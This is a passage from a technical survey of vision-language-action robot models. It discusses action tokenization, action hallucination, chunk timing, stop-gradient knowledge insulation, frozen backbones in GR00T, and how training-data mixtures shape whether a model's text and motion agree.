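Tokens can also lose details that would help someone describe the movement in words. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, trained classifiers to recover the verb of an instruction, such as "push" or "sweep", from recordings of a real robot arm. On a measure that weights 17 verbs equally, the classifiers scored 53.0 out of 100 from the continuous movement and 30.3 from FAST tokens. The study used about seven tokens for every eight time steps, and the loss generally grew with stronger compression, so the gap may be different for the FAST tokens in the π models.

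*HybridVLA* (2025) presents a model that first generates continuous actions by diffusion, then lets its action tokens attend to them. It combines the two when the tokens' average confidence is high and otherwise uses the diffusion actions alone. This makes the tokens more like a report of the motion, but it may reduce performance. Driess and colleagues tested a slightly modified version on putting household items in a drawer, and it did much worse than their own model, which keeps the tokens and continuous actions separate. They attribute the difference to the attention mask.

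### Movements that fit none of the options

In the examples so far, the robot has always reached for one cup or the other, but a model can also generate movements that violate physical constraints, such as a grasp through a solid object. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) calls these movements action hallucinations and argues that some of them result from how such models generate motion, regardless of how much data developers collect. The paper analyzes action heads that turn noise into movements, including those that use flow matching and diffusion, and identifies three barriers.

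The topological barrier arises when safe movements fall into separate groups. A robot on its way to a microwave can pass a kitchen island on the left or on the right, but it cannot drive through the island. If one noise value produces a left route and another a right route, gradually changing the first value into the second also gradually changes the route. Since no safe route lies between the two groups, some of the noise values in between must produce an unsafe route. Values very close to these also produce unsafe routes, so the probability of an unsafe route is above zero.

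The proof assumes that the noise comes from a single connected region, as noise drawn from a bell curve does, and that the movement changes continuously with the noise. Soh and Lim also give the action module perfect information about the scene, so perception errors cannot explain the result.

How often forbidden movements occur depends on W/L, where W is half the width of the forbidden gap and L limits how much the movement can change for a given change in the noise. For two equally likely routes, the paper's bound gives forbidden movements in at least 8% of draws when W/L is 0.1 and at least 0.8% when it is 0.01. A head can therefore make them rare by responding more sharply to the noise, or avoid them by always taking the same route.

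Datres and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in simulated navigation. Success rates were 100% and 99% on two tasks where the movement changed sharply between routes, but 47% and 41% on two where it changed more gradually. In the second pair, many of the noise values between routes led to invalid paths. Those tasks also had 16 routes each instead of two or four, so the gradual change may not be the only cause of their lower success rates.

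The theorem does not quite fit the table scene, because reaching into the gap between two cups is usually safe, though useless. The same reasoning still predicts that some movements will go toward neither cup. If 6% of runs do so, half of them runs that would otherwise have gone left and half right, the motion goes left in 57% of runs and right in 37%. Agreement with independently sampled text then falls from 54% to 0.7 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0.37 = 51%.

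Soh and Lim discuss one remedy, which is to make the choice in a discrete step before the action head runs. A written subtask such as "pick up the left cup" can do this if the motion follows it, since the action head then has only one group of movements to cover. They caution that the planner must then make the choice and may choose wrongly.

The precision barrier applies even when there is only one way to do the task. To put a key in a lock, the robot needs a movement within a small tolerance of the correct one. If the movement must be exact in three dimensions, halving the tolerance means the head must pack its probability about eight times as densely around the correct movement. In theory, a flow-matching head can do this only by squeezing a large region of noise into a small region of movements, not by sending many separate regions of noise to the same place. Using several refinement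 steps reduces how much each step has to squeeze, and the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. Soh and Lim note that this fits the finding by Pan and colleagues that refinement matters more than covering several options. A near miss at the lock still matches the text "insert the key", so this kind of failure can occur even when the text and motion fully agree.

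The horizon barrier arises because the chances of success at each step multiply. A robot that has at most a 95% chance of making a useful movement at each of 20 steps completes the whole task at most 36% of the time. Generating several plans and checking them helps only if the checker is reliable, because every extra candidate is another chance to accept a bad plan. If the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad plans, the chance of accepting at least one over ten rounds can be up to 10%. Soh and Lim recommend using the checks to steer the search toward better plans and checking again at intermediate steps.

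These results concern physical validity and success, and Soh and Lim do not measure whether a model's text matches its motion. The topological barrier matters only when a model covers several separate options, and Pan and colleagues found little sign of this on common benchmarks. For most of the argument, Soh and Lim treat the robot's observations and the effects of its actions as deterministic, and they leave a fuller treatment of perception, memory and randomness to later work.

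### Movement that outlasts its text

Timing can also cause a mismatch. Black and colleagues had π0 carry out part of each chunk without correcting it from new camera images. The model generates a new chunk after 25 commands (half a second) on robots that run at 50 commands a second, and after 16 commands (0.8 seconds) on two slower types of arm. Blending overlapping chunks hurt performance. If the subtask changes from "pick up the left cup" to "pick up the right cup" just after a chunk begins, the arm keeps reaching left until the next chunk starts.

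Many systems generate the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one, so that the arm does not pause. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes a version that runs the model in a background thread. By the time a new chunk is ready, the robot has already used commands from the old chunk in place of the new chunk's first few. *FutureRTC* (2026) calls the gap between the observation and the execution a "prediction-execution misalignment".

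Suppose the model starts a new chunk every 0.5 seconds and takes 0.1 seconds to generate it. If the text changes just after the model starts, that chunk still depends on the old text. The robot receives the chunk 0.1 seconds later and follows it until the next one arrives, so the arm can follow the old text for almost 0.6 seconds after the text on the screen changes.

Methods that keep the motion smooth may prolong the effect. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) explains that the earlier real-time method guides the new chunk with all the remaining commands of the old one, while its own method uses only those the robot will carry out during the delay. With both methods, the new chunk has to continue a movement that began under the old text. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the random starting noise with recently executed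 actions, which could also favour continuing toward the left cup. None of this work tests what happens when the text changes mid-movement.

A log that matches text and motion by clock time would count these delays as disagreements. To distinguish the delays from cases where the text and motion reflect different choices, a developer has to record which text, if any, the model received when it generated each chunk of motion.

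## Blocking gradients from the action module to the language model

At run time the text and the motion are separate outputs, but during training an error in one can change the other. For each weight, training computes a gradient, which measures how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The action expert computes motion from the backbone's activations, so the motion error also has a gradient for the backbone's weights, which produce the text. A stop-gradient keeps the motion error's gradient from reaching those weights.

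### How an untrained expert changes the backbone

A new VLA combines a backbone trained on huge collections of images and text with an action expert whose weights are random. To illustrate the problem with one weight in each, suppose the backbone weight is 1, the expert weight is −0.5, the input is 1 and the correct motion is 1.

activation = 1 × 1 = 1

motion = −0.5 × 1 = −0.5

squared error = (−0.5 − 1)² = 2.25

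The expert is at fault here. With a weight of 1, it would turn this activation into exactly the right motion. But the error has a gradient for both weights:

gradient for the expert weight = 2 × (−1.5) × 1 = −3

gradient for the backbone weight = 2 × (−1.5) × (−0.5) × 1 = 1.5

Each weight moves against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the expert weight rises from −0.5 to −0.2, which is the right direction. The backbone weight falls from 1 to 0.85 because the expert weight has the wrong sign, so a smaller activation reduces the error in the expert's output.

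Suppose the model also has a language head with a weight of 1, and the head's correct output for this input is 1. The output is exactly right before the update and off by 0.15 afterwards, although the training example contained no text. With more steps, the backbone weight falls to about 0.80, climbs again once the expert weight turns positive, and settles near 1.15, with the expert weight near 0.87. Their product is 1, so the motion is correct, but the language head outputs 1.15 instead of 1.

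A stop-gradient, written sg, passes the activation forward unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant:

motion = expert weight × sg(activation)

The backbone weight now has a gradient of zero and stays at 1. Only the expert's weight changes, from −0.5 to −0.2 and eventually to 1, and the language head's output stays the same.

Singh (2026), in *AEGIS*, measured the same kind of damage in a full-sized model. When he fine-tuned PaliGemma 2, a newer relative of π0's backbone, on LIBERO without safeguards, its error on held-out questions about images doubled within 300 steps.

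Driess and colleagues attribute the damage to the expert's random starting weights, as in the example above. One of their baselines supports this: it generates continuous motion with the backbone's own weights, adding only small input and output layers, and it followed instructions better than π0. Singh instead attributes the damage to the motion gradient being concentrated in a few directions. He split the gradient of one weight matrix into independent directions and ranked them by size. The top 20 held more than 92% of the motion gradient's energy, but only about 38% of the energy of the gradient from answering questions. A robot command in LIBERO has seven numbers, while the language head scores 257,000 tokens, so the motion error strongly changes the weights along a few directions that many other abilities share.

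If random weights are the whole cause, a developer could avoid most of the damage by training the expert alone for a while before letting its gradients reach the language model. If the shape of the gradient is the cause, the damage would continue however good the expert became.

### The stop-gradient inside attention

In π0 and its successors, the expert and the backbone meet only in attention, so that is where the block has to go. Write b for slots that use the backbone's weights and a for slots that use the expert's. Leaving out the attention mask and the division by √d, Driess and colleagues compute each layer as follows:

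output for backbone slots = softmax(Q_b K_bᵀ) V_b

[P_ab, P_aa] = softmax([Q_a sg(K_b)ᵀ, Q_a K_aᵀ])

output for action slots = P_ab sg(V_b) + P_aa V_a

P_ab holds the attention weights from action slots to backbone slots, and P_aa holds those among the action slots. The backbone's keys affect how much attention the word "left" gets, and its values determine what information from that word reaches the action slots. The gradient of the motion error could reach the backbone through either the keys or the values, so both need a stop-gradient. There is no other path, because the queries are computed with the action expert's own parameters and backbone slots never attend to action slots. The stop-gradients also protect the image encoder, since the gradient could reach it only through the backbone.

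Blocking the gradients affects only which weights the motion error can change during training. It doesn't change the forward computation, so if a developer deleted every stop-gradient after training, the model would still produce the same text and motion from the same inputs and noise.

Driess and colleagues call the full recipe knowledge insulation. It combines the stop-gradient with a version of π0.5's two-part loss, in a single training stage:

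loss = −Σ M_text × log p(next token | earlier tokens) + α × M_act × ‖(noise − action) − estimated velocity‖²

M_text is 1 at positions where the model must predict the next token and 0 elsewhere. M_act is 1 for examples that contain a recorded movement and 0 for others, such as captioned photographs. These masks let one training run mix robot demonstrations with web data.

When the motion error and the token error both train the backbone, α sets how much the motion error counts relative to the token error. A stop-gradient makes the two errors train separate weights, so they no longer need balancing. Driess and colleagues therefore set α to 1, whereas π0.5 had used 10.

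### Why the backbone also has to predict actions

Driess and colleagues write that blocking the expert's gradient is sensible "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions as part of its language output.

In the one-weight model, suppose the input is the distance between the gripper and the left cup, and the pretrained backbone ignores it because image captions rarely depend on such distances. The backbone weight is then 0, so the activation and the motion are 0 whatever the expert weight is. The expert's gradient is proportional to the activation, so it is also 0 and the expert can't learn. With gradients to the backbone blocked, the expert's error can't change the backbone weight either. FAST tokens solve this because the language head has to predict the movement too, which trains the backbone to represent the distance.

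Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) gives the same explanation in plain terms and adds that the token loss interferes much less with what the backbone has already learned.

The kind of token also matters. When Driess and colleagues replaced FAST tokens with plain bins, the robot cleared a table less well, though still better than with continuous training alone. With bins, keeping only every fifth command worked better than keeping all of them, which fits the earlier finding that neighbouring commands are nearly identical.

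### Results on real robots

Driess and colleagues retrained several designs on their own data to find out which part of the method matters. Five of the designs differ in how the backbone learns about motion.

| Design | Backbone learns discrete actions | Expert's error changes the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge insulation | Yes | No |
| Joint training | Yes | Yes |
| π0 | No | Yes |
| π0-FAST | Yes | There is no expert |
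| Frozen backbone | No | No |

Joint training is the closest comparison, because it is the same model without the stop-gradient.

In the items-in-drawer task, one arm opens a drawer, puts three objects in and closes it, for up to five points. The kitchen it works in does not appear in the training data. In table bussing, an arm follows spoken-style commands to sort 12 objects into a bin for dishes and a bin for trash, earning one point per object. Each design got ten attempts per task.

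Knowledge insulation scored highest on items-in-drawer. Joint training and π0 had trouble following the instructions, and many attempts with the other designs failed at opening the drawer. Physical Intelligence gives the probability of seeing such a gap by chance as 0.049 against joint training, 0.030 against π0-FAST and below 0.001 against both π0 and the frozen backbone. The large gaps are convincing. The comparison with joint training isolates the effect of the stop-gradient, but it only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05 and would fail a standard correction for four comparisons. In a third task, folding shirts, the probabilities were 0.083 for joint training and 0.782 for π0-FAST, so there was no clear difference between those designs and knowledge insulation in ten attempts.

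The frozen backbone scored 0%, which is the best evidence for the condition about predicting actions. PaliGemma's pretrained activations evidently lacked information these tasks needed, and the action expert could not make up for it.

On table bussing, joint training also did well when all the data came from one type of robot, but with data from 12 robot configurations, it completed less of the task than knowledge insulation did. π0 eventually performed about as well as the insulated model on this task, but took 7.5 times as many training steps. Learning both versions of each movement adds about 20% to the training compute. If that applies to every step, the insulated model reached similar performance with about a sixth of π0's compute (1.2 / 7.5 = 0.16).

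Standard benchmarks show smaller differences. On tabletop tasks with the robot setup of DROID, a public collection of demonstrations, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and π0-FAST scored 0.45, each plus or minus 0.09, so the ranges overlap. In LIBERO's suite of long tasks, the insulated model completed 85.8% and π0 completed 85.2%. LIBERO is a poor test of this recipe because a model can complete many of its tasks without a meaningful instruction.

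Driess and colleagues also tested whether π0's weak results came instead from how it receives the robot's joint positions. π0 takes them as continuous numbers, while their own model takes them as text. They tried both formats in both models, and π0 did worse with each.

### Following instructions without a stop-gradient

Training on general image and text data from the web can also keep a model responsive to language. When Driess and colleagues included this data in joint training without a stop-gradient, the model followed instructions well in table bussing and in tests with unfamiliar objects. When they removed the data, language following dropped much more in the jointly trained model than in the one with a stop-gradient. The stop-gradient prevents the motion error from damaging the model's existing abilities, while web data keeps retraining the abilities that the error damages. For objects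 the robot had never handled, the web data mattered most.

Driess and colleagues report that their model still sometimes ignores instructions even with both protections in place, and they suspect correlations in the training data. If the demonstrators nearly always took the left cup first, the action expert can lower its error by learning to go left regardless of the instruction. A stop-gradient doesn't prevent this, because the shortcut can form entirely inside the expert.

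All these results are about the robots' behavior. Driess and colleagues infer from the robots' ability to follow instructions that the backbone kept its knowledge, but they do not report how well the trained models answer questions or write subtasks. The stop-gradient also protects the text only from damage caused by the action module's gradients. Training on FAST tokens and every other kind of token in the mixture still changes the backbone.

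### Later models and repeated tests

Developers quickly adopted the recipe. Ai and colleagues use it in π0.7, which builds on the architecture of π0.6. The earlier model also predicts each movement both as FAST tokens and as continuous commands. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the recipe to a robot model for scientific laboratories, but in two stages. They first train the backbone on FAST tokens, then attach an action expert behind a stop-gradient, so the backbone already encodes information about movement when the expert starts to learn. Kadam and Parsa treat insulation as a refinement that applies across families of action modules.

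In *FineART*, Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) had to add both knowledge insulation and subtask writing to the public version of π0.5 they started from. Fine-tuning such a version without adding knowledge insulation lets gradients from the motion error reach the backbone, and the model's text may deteriorate as a result.

Choghari and colleagues then ran one of the few independent tests of the stop-gradient on real robots. They trained four versions of their two-armed model, with and without the stop-gradient and with and without practice in predicting the next subtask as text. The average success rates over six tasks were:

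| | With subtask training | Without subtask training |
|---|---|---|
| With stop-gradient | 28.0% | 26.0% |
| Without stop-gradient | 24.7% | 17.3% |

The stop-gradient raised success by 8.7 points without subtask training and by 3.3 points with it. As in the earlier result with web data, it mattered less when the backbone had more text to learn from. The success rates for individual tasks are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 attempts per task. If so, the 3.3 points come from 42 successes instead of 37 in 150 attempts, which could easily be chance. The effect also varied by task, since with subtask training the stop-gradient raised success at sorting tools from 12% to 28% but lowered it at a task with a towel from 44% to 32%.

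This test can also help explain why the damage occurs. The expert in the released π0.5 is already trained, so any benefit cannot come from shielding the backbone against an expert with random weights. A real benefit would support Singh's explanation, or at least show that random weights are not the only problem.

Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *LAP*. They trained two baselines to compare with their own method, one with FAST tokens and a stop-gradient and one in the style of π0, with neither. On a robot that appeared in the training data, the two performed about equally. Training lasted only 15,000 steps, so a recipe that learns several times faster should have been well ahead. On unfamiliar robots, the model with the stop-gradient predicted movements somewhat more accurately, with an error of 0.168 against 0.189. The advantage that Driess and colleagues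 found over π0 may therefore depend on their data and on their tasks, many of which were long and required the robot to choose among objects.

### Letting part of the gradient through

A full block has a cost, because it removes the continuous motion data as a source of learning for the backbone. Singh proposes to remove only the harmful part. Before robot training, his method records the average and spread of the backbone's activations in each layer on 3,000 image questions. During training it computes two gradients per layer, one for the motion error and one for the drift away from those recorded statistics. If the two conflict, it subtracts the conflicting part:

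new gradient = g_motion − (g_motion · g_drift / ‖g_drift‖²) × g_drift

Suppose a layer has two weights, the motion gradient is (3, −1) and the drift gradient is (0, 1). Their dot product is −1, so following the motion gradient would increase the drift. The formula changes the motion gradient to (3, 0), which still updates the first weight but leaves the second unchanged.

In Singh's experiment, this removed only 0.62% of the motion gradient's energy. After robot training, the model scored 60.23% on a test of image questions, compared with 60.15% before, and its motion error fell as fast as without protection. He used one backbone and one simulated benchmark, so it isn't yet clear whether this holds for a model that learns from many robots. Unlike knowledge insulation, the method still lets errors in continuous motion change the activations that the language head reads, but it doesn't require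 the text to match the motion any better as a result.

### Frozen backbones in GR00T

NVIDIA has mostly protected its backbones by freezing their weights, so that training doesn't update them. *GR00T N1* describes the two modules in its abstract as "jointly trained end-to-end", but later reports that the language layers stay frozen throughout training while the rest of the model learns.

Freezing a layer fixes its weights but, unlike a stop-gradient, still lets gradients pass through to earlier layers, which in N1 include the image encoder. The motion error could therefore change how the model encodes the two cups, even though the layers that process the word "left" stayed the same. Any text from that backbone would then depend on image features that its language layers had never received during training.

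| Version | Parts of the backbone that robot training changes | Language following on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | Image encoder | 46.6% |
| N1.5 | None | 93.3% |
| N1.6 | Top four layers, during pretraining | Not given |
| N1.7 | Not stated | Not given |

The percentages come from a test in which NVIDIA put two fruits on a table and told a humanoid robot to place one of them on a plate. Random choice would pick the right fruit half the time, so N1's 46.6% suggests that the instruction barely affected its choice. Both versions reliably put a fruit on the plate, but N1.5 usually chose the right one, which raised overall success from 43.3% to 83.0%. In Language Table, a simulated test of instruction following, versions of N1 and N1.5 trained from scratch succeeded in 52.8% and 93.2% of attempts, respectively.

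NVIDIA attributes much of this gain to the frozen backbone and a simpler link between the image encoder and the language model. But N1.5 also had a backbone tuned to locate objects from descriptions, an extra training objective about future observations, and new synthetic data. The figures therefore show that a model with a fully frozen backbone can follow instructions well, but they don't establish that freezing caused the gain.

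These results also conflict with the 0% that Driess and colleagues measured for a frozen backbone. The most likely reason is that the two frozen backbones contained different information. NVIDIA had prepared its backbone for locating objects and for physical understanding, and N1.5's four-layer adapter could reorganize the activations before the action module read them. Driess and colleagues froze an ordinary PaliGemma and attached a small expert directly. Their tasks were also harder than moving a fruit to a plate. "If and only if" is therefore too strict as a general rule. The action module needs a backbone whose activations already contain the information for the movement, and training the backbone to predict discrete actions is one way to put it there.

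According to NVIDIA, N1.6's backbone had already been trained to predict next actions, which brings this version closer to the condition that Driess and colleagues set. NVIDIA still lists following instructions across many tasks as an unsolved problem for current VLAs, and says finer subtask labels help but do not make instruction following robust. In its N1.7 announcement, NVIDIA does not say which layers changed during robot training.

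### Training the backbone on descriptions of motion

A pretrained language model has to learn what FAST tokens mean. Zha and colleagues' language-action pre-training (LAP) keeps the stop-gradient but trains the backbone to predict ordinary sentences, such as "move left 5 cm", instead of FAST tokens.

A program writes these sentences from the recorded movement, without human labelling. It adds up the changes in the hand's position and rotation over a chunk of 16 commands, rounds them to whole centimetres and degrees, and fills in a template, omitting any that round to zero. If the hand ends up 5 cm further left and 3 cm lower and the gripper closes, the description includes all three changes. Half of the descriptions use directions relative to the robot's base and half relative to its hand. The prompt specifies which, because "left" can mean a different direction in each.

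The loss has the same form as before, with the descriptions in place of FAST tokens and a weight of 0.8 on the token error in pretraining. As with FAST tokens, an attention mask keeps the description and the expert's commands from attending to each other. Zha and colleagues say the stop-gradient is optional in their method, but they found that it helps preserve the backbone and stabilizes training. At run time only the expert operates, at 25 Hz on an RTX 4090, and the robot moves without producing any description.

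They compared this model with the FAST baseline described above, which uses the same architecture and data. On three unfamiliar robots, with 20 attempts at each of two tasks per robot, LAP succeeded more than half the time on average, about twice the rate of the strongest baseline. On the familiar robot, it led by about 15 percentage points. Its prediction error on unfamiliar robots was 0.151, compared with 0.168 with FAST tokens. The expert's gradient didn't reach the backbone in either model, so the difference must come from what the backbone learned from each kind of token.

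LAP's descriptions make it easier to check whether text and motion agree, an advantage its developers did not set out to test. Many movements fit a subtask such as "pick up the left cup", so a person has to judge whether a movement matches it, but "move left 5 cm" can be checked by arithmetic. A developer could have the language head write a description, add up the expert's commands over the same chunk and compare the two. In every training example the description and the commands agree up to rounding, because one is computed from the other. The trained model's outputs can still differ, because they would be two separate samples.

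### What still ties the text to the motion

Suppose that in a demonstration labeled "pick up the left cup", the robot reaches for the left cup. If an insulated model gives "right" too high a probability, the token error adjusts the backbone and language head to make "left" more likely. If the model's text correctly says "left" but the expert moves the arm toward the right cup, the motion error changes only the expert, not the weights that produce the text. Both errors push an output toward the demonstration, but neither pushes the text and motion to match each other.

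Removing the stop-gradient would let the motion error change activations that the text also depends on, without adding a comparison between text and motion. The one-weight example shows that this can make correct text wrong, but it could also help. If the backbone barely distinguished the two cups, errors in reaching for them would train it to distinguish them better, and its text might improve. In an insulated model, only the token losses can do that. Wulff and Cangelosi describe the expert's understanding of the scene and the instruction as inherited entirely from the backbone, and with insulation the expert cannot improve what it inherits.

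That leaves the discrete action loss as the only link training provides between the model's text and the robot's motion, apart from any text the program feeds to the expert as input. The loss is effective at one thing, getting information about the movement into the shared activations. A frozen PaliGemma scores 0%, while an insulated one leads the comparison, and the expert benefits even though it never reads a FAST token. If the text names the left cup, the activations very probably contain what the expert needs to reach it.

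The loss is much less effective at making the expert choose that cup. The language head learns to predict words and FAST tokens as separate items, and the loss does not measure whether they match. In the recipe of Choghari and colleagues, 30% of the examples in each batch train the model to write a subtask. The other 70% train FAST tokens and continuous motion with the correct subtask already supplied, so the model never has to produce a sentence and a matching movement together.

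The connection from text to motion also has two steps, and either can fail. Suppose the sampled words and the sampled FAST tokens refer to the same cup in 95% of runs, and the FAST tokens and the expert's movement go to the same cup in 90%. The text and the movement could then agree in as few as 85% of runs. Better training raises these percentages in scenes with one sensible option. But if demonstrators chose different options in the same scene, separately sampled text and motion will often differ, even in a model that fits both losses perfectly. This is true with or without a stop-gradient, unless the expert receives the sampled text.

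## Which data trains the text and which trains the motion

A captioned photograph can train a model's text but not its motion. Recordings of a robot arm can train the motion, but they may not include any sentences to train the text. The mixture of data therefore determines whether the text and motion are ever trained on the same image.

### The data behind π0.5

Black and colleagues train π0.5 on six kinds of data, in two stages.

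| Data | Images | Trains text | Trains motion | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots tidying homes | Robot cameras in about 100 homes | No | Yes | Both |
| Fixed arms in homes | Robot cameras in many homes | No | Yes | Both |
| Laboratory robots of many types | Robot cameras, mostly in laboratories | No | As FAST tokens only | First |
| Subtask labels | The robot recordings above | Yes | Yes, with the label as input | Both, but only homes in the second |
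| Web data | Photographs | Yes | No | Both |
| Verbal instructions | Mobile robots' cameras | Yes | No | Second |

People labeled the subtasks in every recording that involves several steps. The model learns to write the label, such as "pick up pillow", and to predict the movement that follows it. It also learns to mark the relevant objects with boxes before it writes the label. The web data covers captions, questions about images, and object locations, with extra pictures of indoor scenes.

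The verbal instructions come from experts who steer a robot with language alone. An expert picks a subtask command, the already trained model carries it out, and the expert picks the next one. These commands then become training targets for the text output.

The first stage lasts 280,000 steps and uses only discrete tokens, with movements encoded as FAST tokens and no action expert. The second stage adds a randomly initialized action expert and lasts another 80,000 steps, with a weight of 10 on the motion error. For this stage, Black and colleagues keep only successful episodes below a length limit and leave out the laboratory data. That data can therefore affect the expert's movements only through what the backbone learned from it.

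The data from mobile robots doing housework amounts to about 400 hours and makes up only 2.4% of the examples in the first training stage.

Even on the same robot, the model receives images from all four cameras when it writes a subtask, but only from the forward camera and the two wrist cameras when it generates motion. The text can therefore name an object that only the backward camera shows.

### Text and motion from separate images

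Suppose a developer trains the text only on web photographs and the motion only on robot recordings:

loss = average text error on web images + average motion error on robot images

Neither term of the loss covers the text that the model writes for a robot image. The model could minimize both terms and still write "pick up the left cup", "pick up the right cup" or something unrelated when its camera shows the table, because the choice of text would not change the loss. This is disjoint supervision, meaning that the two outputs learn from sets of examples that do not overlap.

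The text would rarely be arbitrary in practice, because a backbone that can name cups in photographs will usually recognise them through a robot's camera too. But the text would reflect what people write about photographs, not the demonstrations that train the motion. If the demonstrators always took the cup nearer the gripper, the motion module would learn that habit, but the text training data would contain no example of it.

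Ordinary tests would not expose a divergence between text and motion. A developer might test the text on questions about photographs and the motion on robot tasks, and see both scores rise. But given the same robot image, the text and the motion might agree on which cup comes next no more often than two separate guesses would.

Subtask labels supply the missing examples. A recording of the table now pairs a sentence, "pick up the left cup", with a movement toward the left cup. The loss still does not compare the model's two outputs, but their targets match, so the outputs become more alike as each gets closer to its own target. The text can also come to reflect the demonstrators' habit of taking the nearer cup, if the labels specify which cup was taken. If the annotators wrote "pick up a cup" in both cases, the text could not reflect that preference.

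Verbal instructions also train the text on robot images, but they don't include a demonstrated movement. The expert giving them sees how the trained model responds, so an expert who finds that the arm handles "pick up the cup" well and "clear the left side" badly will probably use more commands like the first. This would move the text toward commands that the action module can carry out.

One test by Black and colleagues comes close to completely separating the data that trains the text from the data that trains the motion. They had GPT-4, a general language model, choose the subtasks for π0.5 to carry out. They gave it a description of the task and a list of the most common labels, but did not train it on the robot data. GPT-4 did worse than every other way of choosing subtasks they tried. The test measured progress on household tasks, so GPT-4 may have done worse partly because its subtasks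 were poor plans, not only because they were a poor match for the motion.

Labeled robot images help only if the label matches the movement, and newer training mixtures include recordings where the label may not match. Ai and colleagues train π0.7 partly on failed episodes and on earlier models' attempts. Annotators flag segments with mistakes, such as a failed grasp or the wrong subtask, and the flag becomes part of the prompt. The model can then learn that a reach for the cup on the right follows "pick up the left cup" only when the prompt includes a mistake flag. At run time, the prompt specifies no mistakes.

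Ai and colleagues also drop parts of the prompt at random during training so that the model can work without them. If this removes the flag from such a segment but the label still names the intended cup, the example pairs "left" with a reach to the right, and nothing in the prompt explains the mismatch.

### Sampling ratios and loss weights

Developers have two ways to control how much each kind of data affects the backbone. A sampling ratio sets how many examples of each kind go into a batch, the group of examples used for each weight update. A loss weight sets how much the error on each kind of example counts.

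In a hypothetical batch of ten examples, each robot recording has a motion error of 0.2 and each web question has a text error of 2.0.

| Robot examples | Web examples | Weight on text error | Motion total | Text total | Text's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 53% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 71% |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 69% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 2% |

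Doubling the number of web examples and doubling their weight raise the text's share by almost the same amount, but only the added examples train the backbone on a wider range of objects and questions. Each one replaces a robot recording and brings in a new image. A higher weight makes the backbone change more in response to the web examples it already had, which helps the text when the text and motion errors push the same parameter in opposite directions. The shares are only a rough guide, because a large error can have a small gradient.

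The sampling ratio matters even with a stop-gradient, because web questions, subtask labels and FAST tokens all train the same backbone weights.

Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, trained a model on robot recordings and web-style questions together, and separately varied the share of questions and the weight on the text error. Raising either made the robot worse at tasks from its training data, and setting either too low lost much of the benefit on new tasks. They settled on nine robot examples for each question and a text weight of 0.02, as in the last row of the table.

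The usual training phase has 200,000 steps with 128 examples each. At a ratio of nine to one, a tenth of those examples are question samples, about 2.6 million, which is roughly two-thirds of the 3.8 million in the two datasets used. At eight to two, the model would receive 5.1 million, enough to go through both datasets once and start a second pass. Doubling the text weight instead would add no new images.

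π0.5's weight of 10 on the motion error has the same effect on the balance as a weight of 0.1 on the text error, five times the value that Lin and colleagues chose. The comparison is loose, because π0.5's text error also includes FAST tokens and the errors in the two projects may differ in scale.

Physical Intelligence has published the loss weights but not the sampling ratios for π0.5 and for the models in its knowledge-insulation study. It names the web datasets in both cases and gives the 97.6% figure for π0.5, but does not break that figure down by source. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much of π0.5's text training used robot images rather than photographs, and without that they cannot judge how disjoint its supervision is. Lin and colleagues, most of whom work at Toyota Research Institute, published their ratios, as did Choghari and colleagues for their version of π0.5.

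### Removing sources from π0.5

Black and colleagues retrained π0.5 without some of its data sources and tested each version on four tidying tasks in mock homes, with about ten attempts per task. Performance fell significantly without data from the fixed arms or from the laboratory robots, and it fell further without both. Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference.

Web data mattered more when the instruction named something unfamiliar. In this test, the robot was told to move one of five objects on a kitchen counter. Black and colleagues put the named object farther away than the others, so a robot that ignored the instruction should have picked it at most about 20% of the time. Some trials used kinds of objects absent from the training data, such as a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles. In those trials, the version trained without web data followed instructions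 significantly worse. Driess and colleagues found much the same with unfamiliar objects in the knowledge-insulation study.

Web photographs contain no movements, so their benefit to the robot's choice of object must have come through the shared backbone. Training text and motion on separate data can therefore improve both. For example, better recognition of a funnel could help the model both name it in text and reach for it with the arm. This would not ensure that the text and the motion both select the funnel when a pill bottle would also work.

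A model can also learn to follow instructions without learning to write. Black and colleagues used only robot actions, without web data or subtask labels, to train a version of π0 that had FAST tokens and an action expert. This version followed instructions only slightly less often than π0.5 and far more often than the original π0. Following instructions well is therefore not evidence that a model can produce good, or even usable, text.

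To test the sources that train the text, Black and colleagues kept the motion part of the full π0.5 and changed only the model that chose the subtasks. The robot did significantly worse when that model was trained without web data. It also did significantly worse when the model was trained without verbal instructions, even though these make up only about 11% of the subtask examples from mobile robots. Since the motion part was the same each time, the drop must have come from the text.

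When π0.5 ran without written subtasks, it came second only to the full model. A version that was also trained without subtask labels did significantly worse. Much of the labels' benefit to the motion therefore comes from training, even if the model never writes a subtask at run time.

### Testing one kind of data at a time

π0.5's ablations each remove one part of a large mixture whose proportions are unknown. Lin and colleagues instead started from robot data alone and added one source at a time. They trained 89 models, using about 4,000 hours of robot and human manipulation and 50 million examples of images with text, and ran them 58,000 times in simulation and 2,835 times on a real two-armed robot.

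All the models use PaliGemma 2 as the backbone. The action module reads a single extra slot at the end of the prompt, from the backbone's last four layers, and not the keys and values of every slot as in π0. The study compares these sources:

- **Web-style questions:** questions about where objects are and how they relate, with images.
- **Descriptions of robot movements:** a script writes sentences such as "Left gripper moves forward right down", or GPT-5 writes fuller ones that also name the object.
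- **Other robots:** recordings from 12 different robot setups.
- **Videos of people:** GPT-5 describes the hand movements, or a separate network converts them into discrete codes.
- **Discrete action tokens:** FAST tokens or a more compressed code.

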